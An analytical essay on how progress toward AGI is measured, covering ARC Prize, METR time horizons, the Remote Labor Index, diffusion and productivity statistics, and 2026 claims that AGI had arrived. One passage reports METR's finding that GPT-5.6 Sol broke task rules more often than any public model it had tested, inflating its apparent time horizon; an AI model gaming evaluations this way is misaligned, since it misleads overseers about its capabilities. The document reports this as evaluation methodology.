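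ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but did not claim that it was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and self-improvement. Each new version of the ARC test contains tasks that people can do and AI can't, so a system that has nearly finished one version may start near zero on the next. The score is lower because the new version tests a part of the remaining gap between AI and people that earlier versions did not cover, not because AI has become less capable.

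### How long a task can an AI complete?

Puzzle scores have no natural unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the average time of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

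p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For GPT-5, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. Together these imply a β of about 0.8, which gives the other rows of this table.

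| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The same model can therefore look like a junior colleague or a simple tool, depending on how often it has to be right. Neither end of the table is the correct measure of its capability. A programmer who can test each attempt automatically may be happy with a 50% success rate, since a failure wastes a few minutes, but a pharmacy could not accept 80%. The 99% row is only a rough guide, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure that horizon properly, and a few faulty ones would distort it.

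METR also warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI is usually several times faster. It does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so trying again would often have been useless. The human times come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker. The tasks are mostly about software, and METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to range over several orders of magnitude.

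### Horizons beyond the test's range

By 2026 the leading models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, which made their time horizons hard to measure. METR had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed in May, another model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. In June METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon with three ways of treating those attempts:

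| Treatment of attempts that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

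Even when models follow the rules, the figures depend on the curve fitted to their results. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that a researcher changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The model's occasional real failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks. Leaving out the few tasks that METR had made public cut the 50% horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of them.

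The estimated rate of progress is more robust than the estimate of any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias that grows with task length, which would affect the doubling time.

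A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down are claims about the chosen test. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how hard tasks of each length were for 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. OpenAI and its critics at MIRI argued about whether smooth progress is safe, but whether progress looks smooth depends partly on how it is measured.

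METR changed its test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research, which the title also describes as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones and that time horizons are still growing exponentially. METR also added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

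METR's time horizons have exceeded what people experience at work, probably mainly because a computer could mark all of METR's earlier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extended METR's trend using other benchmarks, so the estimates are not METR's own measurements, and the extension may explain part of the gap. Still, a factor of 33 is far larger than any correction that METR or its critics have suggested for its method.

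### Paid projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had done for money. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each.

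An AI agent has to complete each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare its work with that of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Because people judge the results, the index can include work with no single right answer, such as an animation, which a computer could not easily mark.

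| | Best AI agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure is from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which also puts GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that GPT-5 had reached only 1.7% in October 2025. The rise is partly due to stronger software around the models, which Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says the July tests also used, so the question of what counts as the system arises here too.

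All-or-nothing scoring probably makes progress look more sudden than it was, as it does with five-digit answers. If each project had ten independent requirements, an agent that improved from meeting 69% of them to 91.5% would raise its automation rate from about 2.5% to 41%. The 2.5% rate would greatly understate the agent's initial ability, but a client who needed a finished product would still have been right not to hire it.

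A client in late 2026 would still have to find out which 41% of projects the agent had done well. Checking a floor plan or a game can take an expert hours, and redoing a failed one can use up whatever the client saved on the others. The rate also counts every project equally, so it would overstate the share of paid work that AI can do if the agent succeeded mostly on the cheaper projects.

Like the other measures, the automation rate measures capability, not use. It also covers only projects that can be described fully in advance and handed over. A freelance brief is written for somebody who doesn't know why the task matters or what was tried last time, while an employee usually knows both. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch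 expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

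## 2025 and 2026: the case for counting diffusion, and how diffusion is measured

Capability tests measure what an AI can do on a set task, and the score is the same whether ten people use the system or a billion. Some people therefore want to judge progress towards AGI on a second axis, societal impact, which covers the changes in work, output, institutions and daily life that come from using AI. Many others who stress diffusion say only that it matters more than another rise in capability, and leave it out of their definition of AGI. The two groups can be told apart by asking whether AGI could arrive and change little, since only people who define AGI by capability alone can say yes.

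### Who puts diffusion in the definition

Satya Nadella of Microsoft proposes judging AI by economic growth. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Satya Nadella*, that people who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution should look for similar growth. He called companies' own declarations of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said that "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". He used the number loosely, also mentioning 5% after inflation for developed countries. A month later, according to Madrona's *AI, Ambition, and a $3 Trillion Vision*, he again said that AI's success should be measured by global economic growth.

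At 10% a year the world economy would double in about seven years, compared with 23 years at 3%. Patel noted that 10% of a $100 trillion economy is $10 trillion a year, while the world's wages total around $60 trillion, so growth like that would require AI to replace or supplement a great deal of human labour. The test may still be sound, but Microsoft had its own reason to prefer a demanding one, since its contract with OpenAI still excluded AGI at the time.

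Nadella offered growth more as a replacement for the AGI milestone than as a definition of AGI. When Patel asked whether a machine would ever automate all cognitive labour, Nadella objected that cognitive labour is not a fixed quantity. If an AI sorts his email, he said, he can spend his time reviewing the three drafts that matter, and once AI can do that too, "there will be a third thing". If he is right, the share of work that AI does may never reach 100%, however capable AI becomes.

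OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also come close to counting diffusion. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, a news item, quotes him as saying that AI models are smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and that society is still working out how to integrate them. If integration is part of the remaining 20 percent, then diffusion counts towards AGI. But he may have meant something narrower, such as giving models access to the right software and records, which is mostly engineering.

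Others at OpenAI treat impact as a way to measure progress. In the company's podcast episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalled that conversing naturally, solving mathematics problems and doing research had once seemed like roughly the same goal, but turned out to be quite distinct abilities. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had long been one of OpenAI's milestones on the way to AGI, but he now found such single tests less adequate and looked instead to AI's "actual impact in the world". He was thinking mainly of automated discovery rather than the number of people with a ChatGPT account.

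Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, uses "sociotechnical" to describe safety. In *Event Replay* (OpenAI, 2026), a February talk, he argued that making AI safe means getting acceptable outcomes from the whole social system around it, and that engineers can't decide alone which risks are acceptable. When asked to define AGI, however, he returned to the OpenAI Charter's definition and discussed what models still could not do. He thought changes in society were lagging well behind the technology. He also expected that within a couple of years people would look back and say AI had crossed the threshold, but would be unable to say exactly when. By August, in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he believed society might already have crossed it without fully noticing.

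Altman belongs with those who define AGI by capability. Heath quotes his prediction that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". He later suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. Neither remark would make sense if AGI had to change society to count as AGI. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote that "frontier capability is only part of the job" and that the bigger task was turning it into tools people can use. They also promised to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which assumes that AGI exists before it spreads.

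### Would AGI show up in growth?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He told Patel in October 2025 that he had kept this definition while others loosened it, most often by excluding physical work. His rough guess is that work that could be done from home makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy.

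Karpathy also expected AGI to cause no visible change in economic growth. He had looked for AI in GDP figures and couldn't find it, nor could he find computers or mobile phones, which he considered transformative. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its later features arrived over years, so its effects were spread out and blended into the same growth curve. He expected AI's effects to be spread out in the same way. In a call centre, for instance, AI might take 80% of the calls while people handle the rest and each supervise a team of five AIs.

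Patel disagreed, because he thought true AGI would be "labor itself" rather than a tool that makes labour more productive. Billions of capable artificial workers could start companies and work out how to fit into the economy, as skilled immigrants do. He pointed to Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10% or more for decades, and to the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year without any single decisive invention. Karpathy answered that computers had also taken over labour, including whole occupations, and growth had carried on as usual. He suspected Patel of assuming a sudden jump to a "fully general human in a box". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz thought Karpathy's position indefensible, partly because it denies the premise that AGI would be AGI.

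Mowshowitz has a point. If a machine can do every valuable task at human level, it can do the work of fitting itself into a company, so the slow adoption of phones is a poor guide to how fast it would spread. Karpathy's prediction is much more plausible for the uneven systems he expects. Patel's examples are weaker than they look, though, because Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew largely by adopting methods already invented elsewhere.

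Their disagreement also reveals a problem with Nadella's test, which is that a growth figure can't show AI's contribution without an estimate of what growth would have been without AI. If growth would have fallen to 1% without AI and AI kept it at 2%, AI would account for half of all growth, yet the curve would look the same as before. Karpathy's claim that computers are invisible in the statistics is also not quite right. American productivity growth roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and economists attribute much of the rise to information technology.

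### Reasons for counting diffusion

A definition of AGI can reasonably leave out its effects, even though people prize and fear AGI for them. Similarly, people value a vaccine because it prevents illness, but a vaccine in a freezer is still a vaccine. Calling it one is useful because a health service then knows there is something to distribute.

AI can also have large effects before it spreads. Achiam mentioned that IBM's share price had apparently fallen by about 10% on talk that an AI product might be able to write COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems depend on. Investors were reacting to what customers might do later. Pachocki raised a bigger case, in which a company could use far more computing power on one problem than any ordinary user would pay for, and produce a technology that benefits many people. Patients could take a drug discovered this way without ever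 having used AI, so a count of AI users would not include them.

A better reason is that some weaknesses appear only in real work. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without thinking and lost $62,000 in the first four months. A benchmark of separate tasks might never have combined a landlord, employees and a shrinking bank balance, though a single shop was enough to expose the problem.

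Better tests can also reveal part of the gap. Another Huxiu article reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office procedures. An employer can use the second score to anticipate problems before anybody adopts the model. This reason therefore supports testing AI in realistic conditions much more than it supports making diffusion part of the definition.

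The last reason is that a company could no longer declare success by itself. Nadella complained about this, and his complaint is fair when the company that builds a system also chooses the definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. A national statistics office measuring adoption would have no product to launch. But independent examiners could also check a claim about capability, as the expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 contract was meant to do. A company can also influence adoption, since it can add a great many users by giving its product away or building it into software they already have.

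### From 60% of tasks to 3% of work

A simple calculation shows why people who watch diffusion are often unimpressed by a new model. The share of work that AI changes can be written as a product of three factors:

share of work changed = share of tasks AI can do × share of firms using it × share of those tasks handed over

Suppose AI can do 60% of tasks, 20% of firms use it, and those firms hand over a quarter of the tasks it can do. Then 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.03, so AI changes 3% of work.

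| | Tasks AI can do | Firms using it | Tasks handed over | Work changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20% | 25% | 3% |
| More capable AI | 90% | 20% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Wider and deeper use | 60% | 60% | 50% | 18% |
| More capable AI that firms also trust more | 90% | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| More capable AI with wider and deeper use | 90% | 60% | 50% | 27% |

Wider use makes more difference than better models here because use has further to rise. An AI that could do every task would change only 5% of work if firms used it no more than before. If every firm handed over everything existing AI could do, AI would change 60% of work. Szymon Sidor, a researcher at OpenAI, said on the same podcast as Pachocki that headlines putting AI's economic impact at only 3% or 5% overlook how recently it was close to zero. He saw no reason it couldn't be 10% in a year and 20% in two. Better models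 alone could not reach either figure in this example.

The factors are not fully independent. A firm may refuse to give a task to an AI that fails one time in ten but readily give it to one that fails one time in a thousand. In the fourth row, a more capable AI triples the work changed without any new firms adopting it, because existing users trust it with twice as many of the tasks it can do. Capability and diffusion can therefore rise together, and their contributions cannot be cleanly separated.

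Firms also differ in size. If the 20% that use AI employ half of all workers, the starting figure is 7.5%. The share of work that AI changes also differs from the share of time it saves. If AI reduces the time needed for the changed work by a third, changing 3% of work saves only 1% of working hours.

### Reasons against

If the definition counted use, the same model could be AGI in one country and not in another. Morris and colleagues avoided this by rating potential. In the worked example, this could happen even if both countries had the same laws. If AGI meant AI that had changed at least 10% of work, the model would qualify in a country with the use rates in the third row of the table but not in one at the starting point. Using a world average would not solve the problem, because a model's status would then depend on how quickly a few populous countries adopted it.

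Under a diffusion definition, law and custom would also affect whether a system counts as AGI. Nadella thought the law might be the biggest limit on AI's power, since every legal system is built on the assumption that people own property, have rights and are liable for harm. At present, he said, nobody can deploy a powerful AI unless a human takes responsibility for what it does. A court ruling on liability could therefore halve the share of tasks that firms hand over to a system, and the system might no longer count as AGI even though its developer had changed nothing. Customers who prefer a human teacher or priest would also reduce the share of tasks given to AI.

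Someone who wants to count diffusion could accept all of this and say that "AGI" describes an economy, much as "industrialised" describes a country rather than a steam engine. Countries industrialise by degrees, and one can be far ahead of its neighbour even when the same machines are for sale in both. This use of "AGI" is coherent and probably useful to a finance ministry. But it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether a particular model is AGI, and using one word for both invites confusion.

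The most important objection for safety is the one Kokotajlo raised about GDP, that the signal may come too late. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous as soon as one malicious person uses it, long before it changes 10% of work. The history of electricity suggests that this delay can last decades.

### Dynamos, computers and the J-curve

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to place machines according to the shaft instead of the order of the work, and often stacked them on several floors to keep the shafts short. Many early buyers of electric motors used a single big one to turn the old shaft, which saved some fuel but left the layout unchanged. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in a single-storey building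 in the order of production, and stop one without stopping the rest.

The economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories in 1990 to explain why computers had done little for productivity so far. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. They reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly over the next decade. Factory owners had good reasons to wait, because their steam plants were already paid for and somebody had to learn how to design factories for electric motors. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need many complementary innovations of this sort.

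The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed that statistics make the delay look worse than it is. A firm that adopts a new technology spends a lot of working time on training staff and redesigning procedures. National accounts include the cost of that time but mostly leave out what it produces, because the firm doesn't sell its improved procedures. For example, if 20 of a firm's 100 workers spend the second year redesigning how it works, the accounts include the cost of all 100 workers but mostly leave out what those 20 produce.

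| Year | Workers producing goods | Workers redesigning | Goods sold | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 130 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The redesign is worth as much as the goods the 20 workers would otherwise have made, so true productivity is unchanged in the second year and 30% higher in the third. Measured productivity falls by 20% in the second year, then rises by more than 60% in the third. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve because its graph looks like a letter J. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting all the investments that accompanied computers and software would have put the level of American productivity about 16% above the official figure by the end of 2017.

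The early years of AGI could therefore look like a slump under a definition based on growth. But an enthusiast can also excuse any disappointing figure by calling it the bottom of the J-curve. Looking at investment is a way to check, because the J-curve doesn't apply to a firm that bought subscriptions and changed nothing else. If firms are really reorganising around AI, they should be spending heavily on training and new procedures now, and the ones that spend most should pull ahead later.

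### Two axes side by side

Since each axis leaves something out, a natural compromise is to report both a capability rating for each system and an estimate of how much AI has changed each country or industry.

Rating capability and impact separately handles cases that a single scale confuses. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. That model is extraordinarily capable but has almost no users. A chatbot that a billion people use to tidy up their emails would have far less capability and far more users. Combining capability and impact into one number would require deciding how much tidying of emails is equivalent to proving a theorem. Separate ratings avoid that decision, and the two countries with the same model get the same capability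 rating but different impact ratings.

Reporting both also shows the gap between them, which OpenAI calls the "capability overhang". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the difference between what AI can do and how most people use it as "immense", and in *AI for human agency* the company expects AI to make double-digit GDP growth possible. Its *Ending the capability overhang* (2026) argues that the biggest gains from earlier technologies came from "scaled, everyday use" and not from invention alone. The history of electricity supports this. But OpenAI sells AI, so it has a commercial reason to describe low sales as a problem for society to fix, and not all of the gap is waste. In the worked example, AI could do 60% of tasks and changed 3% of work. The 57-point gap includes tasks where checking the AI takes more effort than doing the work, or where people have decided that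 they want a person.

The two-axis compromise doesn't show which country is ahead if one has better models and the other uses its models more. It also doesn't settle whether "AGI" means a point on the first axis or a region of the whole chart. The least confusing choice is to keep "AGI" for capability and call the second axis "impact", as Altman and Achiam already do. People who care mainly about effects would lose only the word, but they would need a good measure of impact, and the available measures count very different things.

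### What adoption figures count

The most familiar figure is the number of users. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, refers to OpenAI as having a billion. Sidor defended ChatGPT usage as an imperfect measure that keeps researchers honest, because people use ChatGPT for all kinds of purposes, not just the mathematics and programming that researchers admire. But someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who runs agents all day, and OpenAI says its heaviest users differ from others in the range of tasks they attempt as well as in how much they use AI.

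Microsoft's AI diffusion reports estimate what share of people in each country use generative AI. The company starts with anonymised records from devices that run its software, then adjusts for devices missing from those records and for differences in internet access and population. For the second half of 2025, it put the share at about 16% worldwide, 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28% in the United States. American companies had built most of the leading models, so a country can lead in AI capability and still be far behind another in use. The figures don't measure what people used AI for.

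The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, from a sample of about 1.2 million. Until late 2025 it asked whether a firm had recently used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to more than 17%. Most of the jump came from the new wording, since a firm whose accounts department uses a chatbot counts under the second question but may not under the first. The survey also gives small and large firms the same weight, so it is a poor measure of the share of workers affected.

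Surveys of executives produce much higher figures than the Census. Early in 2026, Nicholas Bloom and other economists published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The Census figure and the executives' figure can both be accurate, because a firm is using AI even if only one team tries a chatbot. Neither figure is a good substitute for the third factor in the calculation, the share of tasks that firms hand over.

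Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring that factor. Anthropic uses its own model to sort a large sample of conversations with Claude into the tasks on a US government list of what each occupation does. It also distinguishes between conversations in which a person hands over a whole task and those in which the person and the AI work on it together. In its September 2025 report, 39% of conversations in the Claude app were simple delegation, up from 27% about nine months earlier. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, about three-quarters of use was automation. But the index covers only Claude users, many of them programmers, and a conversation about a legal contract doesn't show whether anybody used the result.

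### Jobs and productivity

Studies of jobs come closer to measuring AI's impact, but their findings conflict. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. They compared workers within the same firm, which rules out a bad year for a whole company as the explanation, but not a slump in a particular occupation. Technology companies, for example, had hired far too many programmers during the pandemic. The September 2026 Huxiu article on GPT-6 puts employment in this age group 19% below the expected level.

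In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, the records ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%. Huxiu also mentions a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely than others to be adding staff. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company is more likely to have money for both AI and new staff.

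These results conflict less than they seem to. The American study is about young people looking for a first job, while the Danish one mostly follows people who already have one. A company can stop hiring juniors without changing anyone else's pay or hours. Denmark may also differ from the United States, and the Danish records end before AI agents could do much.

The results of productivity experiments differ just as widely. Karpathy said he would watch call centres, because the work is digital, repetitive and divided into short tasks. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond had already studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Beginners gained around twice as much, and the most experienced hardly gained at all. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced programmers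 doing 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. With AI they took 19% longer, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

A large gain in an experiment can also appear alongside almost no gain in the national figures, because an experiment measures the gain only for people who have the tool and a suitable task. Suppose AI raises output by 15% on every task it does, a fifth of firms use it, and it does a quarter of their work. Then national output rises by 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.75%. Spread over three years, that is a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is too small to distinguish from the usual variation in productivity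 growth.

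## September 2026: OpenAI's president announces "the AGI era"

In 2026 several prominent people said that AGI had already arrived, although AI's effects were barely visible in national statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a technical achievement is a milestone only if people can tell when it has happened and it has immediate consequences. The 2026 claims are a good test of whether AGI is such a milestone, because we can check whether the people who made them agreed on a date and whether anything followed from their announcements.

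### Claims before September

Early in the year, Nature published a comment in which four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. They thought sceptics asked too much, since no person is free of errors or competent in every field. A blog post from about that time, *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, mentions a similar claim by an investment firm. It also recommends a reply by the philosopher Edward Feser, who found the academics' definition of intelligence inadequate.

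Late in 2025, Altman suggested that AGI had already gone by, regretted that "we never defined that" and proposed moving on to superintelligence, Windows Central reports. He defined a superintelligent system as one that would be a better American president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even a person helped by AI. This is more specific than most definitions of AGI, but it would be hard to apply, since voters rarely agree on which of two human candidates would make the better president.

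Achiam had expected people to be unable to say exactly when AI crossed the threshold, and by August thought it might already have done so. Achiam and Jaffee discussed how most people had quietly adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that AI may have crossed the threshold hard to refute, because a lack of public surprise would be consistent with that claim whether or not AGI had arrived.

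### What Brockman said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces the model as "a new generation of intelligence". Brockman made the remarks about AGI at a briefing for reporters, where he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also thought people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

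Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left others to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts.

Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Brockman was making a historical claim about a period, not claiming that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, but it still began the smartphone era. On this reading, Brockman was close to the directional view, since an era can begin without an exact date. But nobody could check in September 2026 whether, a few years later, people would see that month as the start of an era.

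News reports made Brockman's remarks sound more definite than they were. He had not defined AGI in them, and two outlets supplied different definitions. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he had told journalists Astra qualified as AGI, and gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Kagi News' summary, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), reported that OpenAI said Astra had crossed the threshold, and gave the Charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work.

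In an interview with Stratechery, recorded before the launch, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had once imagined a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". The interviewer suggested that a system would be AGI when it could keep learning after its training. Brockman cared more about whether the system could learn from its user and adapt, and thought it a mere detail whether it stored what it learned in its internal settings or in a file of notes.

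That is a lenient standard. Under the scale Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, a model that uses stored notes may only be compensating for poor memory.

Shortly before the launch, Altman had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Siegler thought Brockman was using it as a marketing term, and was disappointed that OpenAI was so flippant about a word it had done so much to load with meaning.

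### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, was less guarded, writing on social media on 6 September that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years and that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. About a week later, Huang advised people to "run as fast as you can" at a conference where Anthropic's chief executive repeated his call for a slowdown in AI development, according to a Guardian report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

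Huang's commercial interest is a reason to give his opinion little weight, though it doesn't make him wrong. A bigger problem is that he had already announced AGI once that year, and a milestone that can be announced twice in a year isn't much use. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he cited the popularity of AI agents the first time.

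Gary Marcus replied within hours. The market research firm Forrester, in its article *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the main academic conference on AGI, published an evaluation of both men's claims. Since neither had named a test, the society collected tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared them with the public evidence about Astra. Nobody could have chosen these tests to suit the model, but they rest on different ideas of intelligence, so there is no obvious way to combine the results.

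The older tests include Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain from its design. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more mathematical test that automatically generates interactive environments and adjusts to agents of very different levels and speeds. The newer entries include ARC-AGI, Morris and colleagues' levels, and Waymo's comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers.

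| Test | What it examines | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Human-like conversation | Results from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Originality | Results from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
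| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text-only computer interface | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many fields | 57.2% |

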